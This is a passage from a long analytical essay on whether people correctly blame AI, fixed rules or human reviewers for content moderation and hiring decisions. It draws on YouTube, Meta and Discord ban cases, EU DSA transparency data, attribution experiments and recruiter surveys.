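Creators saw the same sentences in each other's rejections and concluded that software had written them. But organisations sent form letters long before they had AI, and they can use the same template whether a model, a rule or a human made the decision, as employers can with rejection emails.

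Some creators looked for finer clues. Enderman's owner checked the label that shows which software posted TeamYouTube's replies on X, and found "Sprinklr Care", a customer service product with AI features. Another creator noticed that a reply beginning "human here" continued with an em dash, which many people associate with chatbots. According to PiunikaWeb, YouTube answered that Sprinklr collects and routes messages and offers staff ready-made text, and that a human agent picks the template or writes the reply. The label identifies only the software, so readers can't tell from it who chose the words. The em dash is even weaker evidence, since plenty of people use it and a human agent might also polish a reply with a chatbot.

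People stated the guess with more certainty as they repeated it. PiunikaWeb reported that YouTube's answer was about support messages, for which human agents choose the templates. A few days later, the same site referred to YouTube's "admission" that it used AI systems to help process appeals. A reader who saw only the later article would think YouTube had confirmed the creators' theory.

Speed and formulaic wording often have the same cause, so a reply with both may be no stronger evidence of automation than one that is only fast, even though it seems more suspicious. Suppose that automated replies always use a template and human replies do so a third of the time. Someone who starts with the 0.75 from the middle row of the table and treats the template as separate evidence will triple the odds and arrive at 0.90. But if humans can reply within a minute only by using a template, every one-minute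 human reply will contain one, so the template adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.75.

The It's FOSS writer took the missed context as a sign of AI, arguing that automated systems could not tell a harmless tutorial from dangerous material. The removal was strange, but the wording of the notice made it look stranger than it was. The notice listed everything the harmful content policy prohibits, including behaviour that risks death, but did not state that any person or software had judged that a Windows tutorial might kill someone. A reviewer who objected to a video about getting round restrictions might have picked the closest category on a list and triggered the same text.

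A fixed rule could also have missed the context. One suggestion on It's FOSS was that words such as "bypass" and "workaround" triggered YouTube's systems. If a keyword filter was responsible, the creators were right that the process was automated but wrong that it used AI. Humans also misread material outside their expertise, especially when rushed. Telling a human's mistake from a model's is harder on YouTube because, according to its help page, its models use data from past human reviews. If reviewers have often removed harmless tutorials, a model that learns from their decisions may do the same.

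This sign may also be getting weaker. When software mostly matched words and patterns, a failure to understand a joke or a lesson was a fairly good reason to suspect software. Today's language models can follow a technical tutorial and explain what it is for. A platform may still use a cheaper, cruder model for moderation, so the mistake could still come from AI, but a tired human is now a plausible explanation too.

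### Inconsistency, scale and silence

Videos much like White's stayed on YouTube. PC Gamer reasonably inferred that the site had no blanket rule against them, although a platform could apply a rule only to new uploads or to videos that users report. Low End Mac complained that White had his videos back while Hrutkay Mods was still waiting. YouTube lifted Britec09's penalty on 2 November.

Different results in similar cases can come from almost any source of decisions. Two reviewers may disagree, or one may change her mind. A learned model can give different scores to videos that look the same to a viewer, and the company may have updated the model between the two decisions. Even a fixed rule can look erratic to people who don't know what it measures. Users' conclusions seem to depend on whom they already suspect. Low End Mac thought that no single human could be expert and consistent enough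 to judge everything on YouTube, and that AI came closest to fitting that description. Years earlier, users who complained to Onlinecensorship.org had often attributed uneven treatment to moderators' political bias.

The owner of Chase Car, a YouTube channel about electric cars, said that an automated system had stopped the channel earning money, that a human reviewer then cleared it, and that YouTube terminated it for spam months later. Search Engine Journal concluded that an AI system can overturn a human's favourable decision. That may be what happened, but another human could have made the final decision, or the channel could have posted something new after the review.

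Several channels were restored only after their owners had attracted attention on X or Reddit, and creators also took this as a sign that a human had finally looked. A human may well have made the reversal, but that does not show whether the original decision was automated, since staff also overrule other staff.

Scale is a better argument for automation, up to a point. Low End Mac put uploads at 500 hours of video a minute and asked whether YouTube could have enough staff to moderate it all. At that rate, 30,000 hours of video arrive every hour, so 30,000 people would have to be watching at any moment. Round-the-clock viewing would take about 126,000 employees working 40-hour weeks. The transgender man who lost his surgery photographs on Facebook had reasoned the same way, and YouTube agrees that it could not manage without automation.

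But this argument is about detection. If software picked out one hour of video in every hundred, about 1,260 employees could watch all of it and make every decision themselves. Reviewing appeals would take even less work, because they come only from people whose videos or channels YouTube has acted against. Red Hot Cyber reports that creators think YouTube lacks the resources to review complaints by hand. They may be right, but the volume of uploads doesn't establish it. Nor do the 12 million deleted channels in the Esports News UK headline, many of which may have been spam too obvious to need any thought. In terms of Bayes' rule, scale should affect a user's prior probability that a decision was automated, but it is weak evidence about any one case, particularly an unusual one that has gone to appeal.

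The last of the six signs is that there is nobody to talk to. White suspected that his support specialist was AI. Enderman's owner said that the only reliable way to reach a person at YouTube was through a large multi-channel network, a company that manages many creators' channels. That difficulty is evidence of how YouTube handles complaints, but a business can employ thousands of human reviewers and still keep all of them away from the public. Similarly, at many employers a recruiter reads the applications, but the rejection comes from an address that accepts no replies. Nor does a recruiter's name at the foot of a standard email, as at Bowdoin College, prove that a person made the decision.

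Like the job applicant who blames AI for a fixed rule, White could have been wrong to blame AI but still right that nobody gave his appeal proper attention. The signs are much better evidence of poor attention than of AI, because a human who rejects a 17-minute video in under a minute with a standard paragraph has hardly considered it either.

### Experiments on guessing the source

Researchers know more about how people guess the source of texts and pictures than about how they guess the source of decisions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) showed that people reading self-presentations, such as personal profiles, relied on plausible but misleading signs. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recounts that these readers took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as evidence of a human writer. Language models can easily write about "my family", so anyone who knows what readers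 look for can make AI text seem human. The paper also cites research on faces in which the people who made the most mistakes were the most confident, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the creators' certainty as evidence.

The models have since improved a great deal, and conversation does not seem to give them away. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked by text chat in groups of three that could include AI agents, then said whether each teammate was human or AI. They made 1,572 judgements in all:

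| Actual teammate | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgements) | 217 | 358 | 110 |
| Human (887 judgements) | 245 | 495 | 147 |

Participants called 32% of the AI teammates AI, but also 28% of the human ones. When they said "AI", they were right 47% of the time, which is little better than picking at random, since 44% of the teammates they judged were AI. The researchers looked for a group of people who could reliably tell the difference and did not find one.

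These participants had a conversation to judge from, as did the judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). The paper reports a Finnish version of the Turing test, in which a judge questions unseen respondents and tries to tell the machine from the human, and the model passed. The paper sorts the judges' reasons into four kinds: linguistic (including slang, grammar and turns of phrase), selfhood, situated and technical. A creator who receives one standard paragraph has far less material and can't ask a question to test a suspicion.

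In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues gave 99 students in Lublin, Poland, a dialogue in which someone asks an AI assistant for advice about exercise and mental health. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote all the dialogues. When asked who created the dialogue they read, 28.3% of the students said two humans, 61.6% said a human and an AI, and 10.1% could not tell. Students who were more aware of the limits of their knowledge were no better at identifying the source, although they were more sceptical of the dialogues that contained pseudoscience.

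The 61.6% is hard to compare with the apparently worse results from the group chats because every dialogue came from AI. A student who suspects AI everywhere would have scored full marks, and the study can't show how often students would have said "AI" about a real conversation between humans. The answer the researchers counted as correct was also only partly true, since GPT-4 had written the human's lines too. The students recognised AI most often in the scientifically accurate dialogue (69.7%) and least often in the mildly pseudoscientific one (48.5%). The researchers note that this fits a common belief that AI sounds too perfect, but with 33 students in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

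### Whether people blame machines for bad news

Chen and colleagues found that people's guesses about who made a picture are closely related to how much they like it. They analysed a 2024 online test run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were made by humans or AI. Half got 60% or fewer right. The 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged its source were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This figure allows for differences in how human the pictures look and in how often people answer "human". The pattern held for all 50 pictures, whether a human or AI had made them.

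Disliking AI art did not prevent people from mistaking it for human work. The most hostile group chose AI pictures as their favourites less often than the most favourable group did (47% against 60%), but in every group, between a third and about two-fifths of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made.

The connection may arise because people enjoy a picture more when they think a human made it, or because they take their enjoyment as a sign that a human made it. People in the blog's test named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so their beliefs about who made each one could have influenced their choice. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment on poetry in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of judging the poem human.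 This makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because readers may form a suspicion about the author while still reading. Something else about a poem, such as a sense that somebody meant it, could also raise both the rating and the chance of guessing that a human wrote it.

If people credit humans with what they like, they might also blame machines for what they dislike, which would help explain why creators were so sure that AI was responsible after losing their channels. But all these studies concern texts, conversations and art, not decisions about the person who is guessing, so participants had no loss or grievance to explain.

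An older experiment did use decisions, and its results point the other way. For *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), Morewedge had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants did not know whether a human or a computer had made the proposal. They more often believed it was a human when the offer was unusually bad for them than when it was unusually good, even when the human partners had no money at stake. In two further experiments, people were most likely to think someone had influenced a gamble when they lost, although they knew that winning and losing were equally likely. In Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, Morewedge says it is easier and more satisfying to blame a missed promotion on someone conspiring against us than on chance or ourselves.

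This result fits the earlier surveys of social media users, who named a person with an agenda more often than software. But it may not carry over to AI today. In 2009 a computer in a laboratory game was close to a random number generator, so "computer" meant roughly that nobody was responsible. People now talk to AI systems that argue and give reasons, and may blame the AI itself. The ultimatum game study also compared very bad offers with very good ones, and some participants may have chosen "computer" for a good offer because they doubted that a stranger would be so generous.

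White's two theories match the two lines of research surprisingly well. He first blamed a calculator that could not reason, then a company with a motive. YouTube said that ordinary reviewers had made a mistake, which fits neither theory. One man's changes of mind can't show which tendency is stronger, and the rest of the dispute doesn't help much, because nearly all the guesses that became public came from people who had lost something. Creators who won their videos back had little reason to ask who had restored them. A better test would send people the same standard notice, with approval or refusal assigned at random, and ask each person whether a model, a fixed rule or a human had decided.

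## Social media: who people think decided and what the records show

Rich White had to guess how YouTube had handled his videos because only YouTube could see the records. In the European Union, platforms now have to publish part of that information. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires them to send users a "statement of reasons" whenever they remove or restrict something, and to file a copy without personal details in the public DSA Transparency Database. The European Commission has maintained the database since 25 September 2023.

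### Two separate fields for automation

According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), two of the 35 fields in the form that platforms fill in concern automation. In the first, the platform enters "yes" or "no" for whether software detected the content. In the second, it classifies the decision as fully, partially or not automated. If a model flags a post and a moderator removes it, the platform should enter "yes" in the first field and "partially" or "not automated" in the second.

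Neither field distinguishes a learned model from a fixed rule. A keyword filter and a large language model both count as automated, so an entry can show that software made the decision but not that AI did. Users also cannot look up their own cases, because nobody can link the public copies to a particular person or post (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

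Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first two months. The platforms classed 60.67% of their decisions as fully automated, 31.48% as partially automated and 7.74% as not automated. Software detected the content in 89.45% of all cases, and in 71.75% of those classed as "not automated". Combining these shares gives nearly 30% of all cases, or about 46 million decisions, in which software found the content but, by the platforms' account, did not decide alone. In these cases, a user could easily be right that software found the content but wrong that it alone made the decision.

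The 60.67% largely reflects TikTok, which filed 64% of the statements and classed the vast majority of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest mostly reported using a combination of software and people. YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn classed most of their decisions as not automated, and X classed all of its decisions that way.

The type of case made a large difference too. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that, with the platform and type of content held constant, the odds that a decision was fully automated were about 77 times as high for content outside the scope of the service as for illegal or harmful speech. People are more likely to feel wronged over something they said than over a post that didn't belong on the service, so software alone may decide a smaller share of the removals people dispute than of decisions overall.

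### Figures for 2025 and 2026

Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. They then compared them with the platforms' transparency reports, in which the DSA requires companies to give totals for the same period. The two often conflicted:

| Platform | Statements filed | How it classed its decisions in the database | How that compares with other evidence |
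|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | Its own report describes extensive automated moderation |
| Instagram | 53 million | None fully automated | Same as Facebook |
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Broadly matches its own report |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated, after detection by humans | Its own report gives very high levels of solely automated moderation |
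| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all not automated | It acted on the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible |

Some of this may result from how companies use the word "automated". Suppose a Pinterest moderator bans one image and software then removes ten thousand copies. The company could call each removal partially automated, because a person judged the image, or fully automated, because nobody looked at the copies. Pinterest's entries would fit such a process, but the researchers do not explain them. They recommend that the Commission define "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" more explicitly.

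X's entries are harder to explain. The company files statements only about illegal content, labels nearly all of it as synthetic media and, for most of July and August 2025, filed almost nothing. Its transparency report is much better, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams produce the report and the database entries. Someone who relied on the official database would conclude that people make practically every moderation decision at X, and could be quite wrong.

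According to the platforms' entries, TikTok's fully automated decisions made up about 24% of all statements in late 2025. Counting every decision at YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn as fully automated would raise the total to only about 33%, compared with 61% in 2023. But the mix of platforms changed, so the drop doesn't show that moderation became less automated. TikTok's share of the statements fell from 64% to 27%, while the share from Facebook and Pinterest, which hardly ever class a decision as fully automated, rose sharply.

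The newest official figure, 43% fully automated, differs from the earlier ones. It comes from the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which by early September 2026 showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. These platforms include shops, and Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, found that Google Shopping alone accounts for most of the database, almost entirely because it delists products. He warns that nearly any total across platforms is "really just measuring Google Shopping", and that nobody audits what the companies enter. A Facebook user can therefore learn almost nothing from the 43% figure about whether a person or software removed her post.

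### How a detection figure becomes a decision figure

During the YouTube dispute, creators cited 94% as the share of removals that AI makes alone. YouTube publishes a similar-looking figure for the share of removed videos that automated systems flagged. In one quarter it was 96.5% (9,126,392 of 9,456,987 individual videos). The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals* puts it at 98% for the third quarter of 2025 (11.89 million of 12.14 million).

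YouTube's chart, however, sorts the videos by "source of first detection" and doesn't show who decided to remove them. In a document on the website of Singapore's media regulator, YouTube likewise describes the count as removals "first detected by automated means". The Business Standard accurately says that YouTube deleted the videos after software had flagged them, but a reader could easily remember this as software deleting them, and then conclude that "AI alone" made the decision.

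According to its enforcement FAQ, YouTube generally sends what its software flags to trained reviewers unless it has a high degree of certainty. Its two examples of automatic removal are spam and new uploads of videos it has already reviewed and banned. Spam made up only 1% of the videos removed in the quarter with the 96.5% figure, while more than half concerned child safety. So if YouTube follows this description and banned videos do not come back very often, reviewers decided many of these cases, but the company does not publish the number.

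Removing a re-upload doesn't have to involve AI. YouTube uses hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from a file. If a new video's fingerprint is on the list of banned ones, the software blocks it. This fixed rule extends the judgement YouTube made when it reviewed the original.

The creators' 94% might still be close to the truth. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported a much higher share of solely automated actions in its European transparency reports for late 2025 than in its database entries. By YouTube's own count, more than half of the removed videos had no views when they came down. This suggests that YouTube removed them quickly, although a video from a small channel can go unwatched for days. The enforcement report can't settle the question, and it is even less help to creators who had lost whole channels. YouTube terminated 4.8 million channels in the same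 quarter, which also removed 54 million videos. The report gives the reasons for those terminations but not how YouTube detected the channels.

### Meta's account bans

In 2026 Meta gave its users a reason to start blaming AI for moderation decisions. On 19 March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, and rely less on outside contractors. It had already used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, but the new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts, and promised in a more detailed page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), that expert teams would make the final decision on those appeals.

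That same month, Meta notified Camille Hanson that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, and the accounts had nearly a million followers. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the case from a New York Times report published in July. Meta accused Hanson of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never identified the post that had broken the rules. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

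In March, Meta announced that it would use more AI, and Hanson lost her accounts. A few months later, Meta laid off thousands of staff, including some who had done this kind of work. Constantin understandably connects these events, but writes that Meta had said in March that AI would handle the appeals, when Meta had promised the opposite for disabled accounts. Hanson has no way to find out whether Meta kept that promise in her case.

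Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, responded that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times had raised.

If Roberts is right, Meta's older tools caused these five bans, and people who blamed the AI that Meta announced in March were wrong. But a user who said only that "AI" had banned her may have been right, since some of Meta's older tools are also AI. "Older tools" is vague and could mean learned models, fixed rules or both. The phrase also comes from Meta, which has an obvious interest in protecting its new product's reputation.

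The 13% figure compares Meta's new AI with human staff and leaves out the older software. It does not help to defend the five bans, because Meta says the new AI did not make them. Roberts also did not explain how Meta had counted mistakes. If he meant mistakes per decision, Meta would still wrongly ban more people than before once the number of decisions rose by about 15%.

Another of Meta's statistics can mislead in the same way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. Because the percentage is of everything posted, it can be tiny even if a large share of the removals were mistakes. For 200 billion posts, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals, so a huge number of people could have a genuine grievance even though Meta can truthfully call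 mistakes rare.

People can be right that software made a decision and still miss what went wrong. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over, Constantin reports. The ban may have been a correct response to something the hackers posted, in which case a better detection model would not have prevented it. Rodney needed someone at Meta to establish that she had not posted the material.

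The difference between old and new AI would matter if users asked Meta to stop introducing new tools, because Meta might then keep the older ones that had banned the five accounts. The petition avoids this problem by calling for an explanation and a human reviewer, which would be as useful to someone banned by a ten-year-old classifier as to someone banned by a language model.

### Discord's bug

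Sometimes the fault is in ordinary code. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025, but gave no details. Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, explained a similar failure more fully in July 2026.

Users had reported that Discord was banning people for posting harmless pictures with grids in them, such as chessboards and the inventory screen of the game Minecraft. In a widely noticed post, one user put this down to a weakness in Discord's "AI moderation", as Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) recounts. Discord then published its own account, which GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes at length. Put in order, the steps were these:

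1. Discord's software compared each uploaded image with known harmful material and flagged anything similar enough. Discord says that this method can produce false positives.
2. The software should then have paused the user's uploads until a member of staff had looked at the image. Because of the bug, it banned the account.
3. Staff reviewed the flagged images and cleared the accounts.
4. The same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans, so they stayed in place.

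Discord counted around 8,200 accounts banned between May and early July and another 200 over a single weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the first figure at about 8,000. Both said Discord had unbanned everyone, but Windows Central reported that a note other users added under Discord's post disputed this.

The users were right that software had mistaken a chessboard for something terrible. The mistake should only have paused their uploads, and staff did recognise the pictures as harmless, but a fault in the enforcement code turned the false alarm into a ban of up to two months. A more accurate model would have raised fewer false alarms, but it would not have fixed the code.

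It is unclear whether AI caused even the false alarm. Many matching systems use a fixed formula to calculate a fingerprint of each image, then flag any image whose fingerprint is close enough to one on a list. Others use a learned model to judge similarity. Discord did not say which kind it uses.

The Windows Central writer found it hard to imagine that anyone had reviewed a Minecraft inventory and decided to ban its owner. According to Discord, nobody had, and its staff correctly cleared the accounts. The article omits that staff cleared them, which makes the company's promise that a person "always" reviews flagged content sound absurd. The promise was false in one respect, though. The bug banned people before any reviewer had agreed to it, so a banned user who complained that no human had made the decision was correct.

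Public registers have since listed the case under AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports of harm from AI in an online monitor. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) describes a bug in an AI moderation system and images "bypassing human review", in a summary labelled as written by AI. The summary in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) is closer to Discord's account and refers to an "automated image-moderation workflow", but a standard line further down the page states that Discord deployed an AI system. Anyone who uses either register to count harms from AI will include 8,000 bans that users guessed were the work of AI but that, on Discord's account, came from a conventional programming error.

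### Shadowbans and beliefs that users cannot check

White knew that his videos were gone, but users who suspect a shadowban can't be sure that there was a decision, because the platform hides their posts without telling them. In a US survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, 9.2% of social media users believed they had been shadowbanned in the previous year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. The most common explanations were their political views (39%) and their positions on social issues (29%).

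The one-in-ten figure combines people who said they "have known" that a platform was hiding their posts with people who could not be sure but "had a feeling or suspected" it. CDT (2021) offered these as separate statements and counted either one as a perceived shadowban. The survey excluded people who used social media less than a few times a week, so the figure refers to fairly regular users.

CDT asked what had first made people suspicious. One possible answer was a fall in likes, comments and shares. This is a weak sign, since a post can also do badly because it was dull or because fewer friends were online. Another possible answer was that their posts did not appear when they looked from a different account. This is a much better test, and some people carry it out together. Researchers at the University of Michigan use the term "collaborative algorithm investigation" for the practice,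 in which users test one another's suspicions and report what they find. Users can confirm in this way that a post is missing from a search page, but not whether a moderator hid it, a rule filtered it out for a banned hashtag or a ranking model gave it a low score.

Asking the company may not help. Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook have all distanced themselves from shadowbanning or denied that they do it. Yet Meta holds a patent, granted in 2015, on showing a blocked comment to its writer so that the writer does not notice the block. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, by a CDT researcher who asked Meta about the patent, quotes a spokesperson's reply that the company's patents "don't necessarily cover the technology used in our products and services". The reply neither confirms nor denies that Meta uses the method.

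Platforms do reduce the reach of posts. Demotions, which make content less visible without removing it, made up a quarter of the 156 million moderation actions that Drolsbach and Pröllochs counted in the EU, where the DSA requires platforms to inform the user. This makes the suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show that any of CDT's American respondents was right. The true share could be lower than 9.2%, because people may mistake an unpopular post for a shadowbanned one, or higher, because an effective shadowban goes unnoticed.

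CDT also asked these users who they thought had "discovered and flagged" them: someone working for the platform, an algorithm, a group moderator or another user. The question was about detection, so even complete answers would not show who users thought had made the decision. CDT also had no platform records to compare the answers with.

### Which way the mistakes run

Nobody can yet calculate how often social media users are wrong about who decided, because that requires both a user's guess and a reliable record of the same case. CDT collected users' beliefs but no records of the decisions, and the DSA database has records that nobody can match to users. The disputes at YouTube, Meta and Discord provide both, but the records are the companies' own public statements, and only people with a grievance had any reason to publicize their guesses.

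People make mistakes in several directions about who or what made a decision, and social media gives only weak support to the idea that these mistakes lean mainly towards AI. In the best-known cases, someone blames AI, or the newest AI, for what a person, a rule or an older system did. The opposite mistake, attributing an automated decision to a person, attracts much less attention, because someone who wrongly believes that a human read her post has little reason to start a petition about AI. Eslami and colleagues found this mistake in 2015, when Facebook users mistook the effects of a filter for a friend's coldness. The DSA database could now encourage it on a much larger scale, if users believe what X and Meta enter there.

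| Direction of the mistake | Main case | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human taken for AI | White blamed AI for removing his Windows videos; YouTube said that the "initial action" was not automated | Weak. It rests on YouTube's word, the statement is ambiguous, and software may have flagged the videos |
| Rule for AI | A Discord user blamed "AI moderation"; Discord blamed a bug in the code that acts on flagged images | Fairly good for the bans, since Discord explained the fault in detail. Unclear for the flags, because the matching may use a learned model |
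| AI for human | Facebook and Instagram class no decision as fully automated, and X almost none, despite signs of extensive automation | Good evidence that the records could mislead people, but no study shows that they have. The 2015 Facebook study did find users making this mistake, about a feed and not about removals |
| Old AI for new | Users and reporters linked Meta's bans to the AI it announced in March 2026; Meta said that older tools had banned five of the accounts | Weak to moderate. It covers five accounts, on Meta's word, and "older tools" may not all be AI |

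## Hiring, credit, schools and public benefits: rules and human choices blamed on AI

Job-seekers often hear that software rejects 75% of applications before a human sees them. The software is an applicant tracking system (ATS), which stores applications and follows each one through hiring. It may include fixed rules, a learned model, both or neither. For *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, the résumé company Enhancv interviewed 25 American recruiters in September and October 2025 and asked where they had come across the claim. Most (68%) pointed to job-seekers who had seen it on LinkedIn or TikTok, 20% to career coaches and résumé blogs, and 12% to the news media.

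Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) is an early example from the news media. A reader in Houston who had applied for several well-matched jobs and got one interview asked whether tracking systems really reject most résumés before a human sees them. The columnist replied that the 75% rejection figure "probably" came from a study by Preptel, a job-search firm, and passed on Preptel's tips for getting past the software, such as avoiding tables and italics. Christine Assaf, a human resources consultant, later traced the number to Preptel but found no study or survey behind it, according to HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants*. Preptel had gone out of business in August 2013, a year before the column appeared.

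HiringThing sells hiring software, so it has a reason to publicise her conclusion, just as Preptel had a reason to frighten applicants. A number without a study behind it could still be right, so it needs checking against what employers do.

### Two surveys by résumé companies

Of Enhancv's 25 recruiters, 23 (92%) said their systems do not automatically reject anyone for a résumé's content, format or design. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, MyPerfectResume's March 2026 survey of 1,000 American human resources staff, seems to contradict them, because 65% of its respondents said AI rejects applicants before any human review. Both companies sell résumé builders. Enhancv advertises templates that recruiters find easy to read, and MyPerfectResume advertises "ATS-friendly" ones, so each has a commercial interest in its result.

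The two surveys may partly describe the same practice in different words. Enhancv's 92% figure excludes knockout questions, which are yes-or-no checks on things like visas and licences, and 84% of its recruiters used them. One recruiter for technical roles estimated that a single question about residence and visa sponsorship removes about 30% of applicants. MyPerfectResume does not define "AI", so a respondent whose system rejects everyone without a work permit could reasonably have answered that AI rejects applicants, though the same rule would not count as automatic rejection in Enhancv's survey.

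Enhancv's sample of 25 recruiters is also very small. Even if the company had picked them at random, the true share who let software reject people on content could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Some of its findings conflict, too. Enhancv says the two recruiters with automatic rejection used Bullhorn and BambooHR, but it also describes one who automatically rejects low match scores on a third system, Phenom. And it concludes that recruiters mostly ignore AI scores, although its figures show that 44% had such a score and everyone who had one used it, nearly all as a guide.

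MyPerfectResume's larger survey is evidence against the 75% claim. Only 3% of respondents said that AI rejects more than 75% of their applicants. Another 11% put the share at 51–75%, 25% put it at 26–50%, and 26% put it at 25% or less. If every employer were at the top of its band, and AI rejected nobody at the remaining 35%, the average would be about 30% of applicants (0.26 × 25 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.11 × 75 + 0.03 × 100). At the bottom of each band, it would be about 15%. These averages count small and large firms equally, so the share of all applications could be higher or lower, but it would reach 75% only if applications were heavily concentrated at the employers where AI rejects the most.

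An application can also go unread without being rejected. One of Enhancv's recruiters expected 400 or 500 résumés for a data analyst job within a week. Another admitted to working "first-come, first-served", and a third would stop looking at new applications after the first 500 or 1,000. Even if an applicant who hears nothing from these employers is right that nobody read her CV, she may be wrong to think that software rejected it.

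Enhancv concedes that a low score can push an application to the bottom of the pile for a job with many applicants, and a recruiter who stops once she has a shortlist will never reach it. Its summary, that people reject résumés and software does not, is therefore also too simple. Recruiters may not think of this ranking as an automated decision, so their accounts of their own systems are not fully reliable.

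### Fixed filters and the spread of AI scoring

Better evidence comes from researchers with no résumé services to sell. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in early 2020. About 63% of the employers used recruitment software that can filter and rank applicants. Among those that used it this way for middle-skills jobs, 48% filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months. The filter applies even if the applicant was ill, looking after a child or moving with a spouse in the army, and the recruiter never sees the application.

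The report presents this as almost half of the companies surveyed. But the researchers asked only employers whose software did the initial filtering or ranking, so the share of all employers is closer to 28% (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48). Of the employers, 88% agreed that their process screens out qualified candidates for high-skills jobs because they do not match the exact criteria, and 94% said the same of middle-skills jobs. In interviews, 78% of business leaders estimated that filtering removes at least half of middle-skills candidates. These are executives' guesses, but they are the closest thing to independent support for the 75% claim.

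However, they support a claim about rules. Somebody at the company chose to set a six-month cut-off or to require a particular certificate. Fuller and colleagues describe the tracking systems as powered by AI and write that "the AI" would disqualify a veteran who has the right skills but lacks the civilian credential. A job-seeker who reads this Harvard report and blames AI for her rejection is repeating its mistake. When the researchers gave out-of-work and underemployed people a list of criteria and asked which ones were stopping them, 36% chose years of experience, so people can readily suspect a rule if someone mentions it.

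Comparatively few employers used AI to judge applicants in 2023. *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, a Rutgers University survey of 233 organisations that spring by Liu, Eaton and colleagues, found that 38% used none of 31 common AI hiring tools. Among those that used at least one, 60% never used AI to evaluate applications and 46% never used it to score or rank candidates. Of all 233 organisations, about a third ever used AI to score or rank people, and only about 11% did so often or always. The tools were more common at the last stage of hiring, which included both making the decision and informing the applicant. Some applicants may therefore have encountered AI only in the message telling them of a human's decision.

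Compared with the 65% in the 2026 survey, these figures suggest that the belief that AI rejects applicants is becoming more accurate. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys asked different people different questions and Liu and colleagues defined AI much more carefully. But three years of rapid progress in language models have made it cheap to read every CV by machine, and one of Enhancv's recruiters, who sympathised with suspicious candidates, said that AI's use in hiring was "absolutely going to grow". Blaming AI for a rejection was probably a mistake in 2014, but a job-seeker who does so now may well be right, even if she relies on the same invented statistic.

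### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may eventually show whether what applicants believe matches what employers' systems did, which the surveys cannot show. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use, and that every employer turned him down. He blames bias in Workday's AI. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. Judge Rita Lin's order described four more people who had each submitted hundreds of applications. All four said they had received at least one "automated" rejection for a job they were qualified for, though "automated" may mean only that software sent the email.

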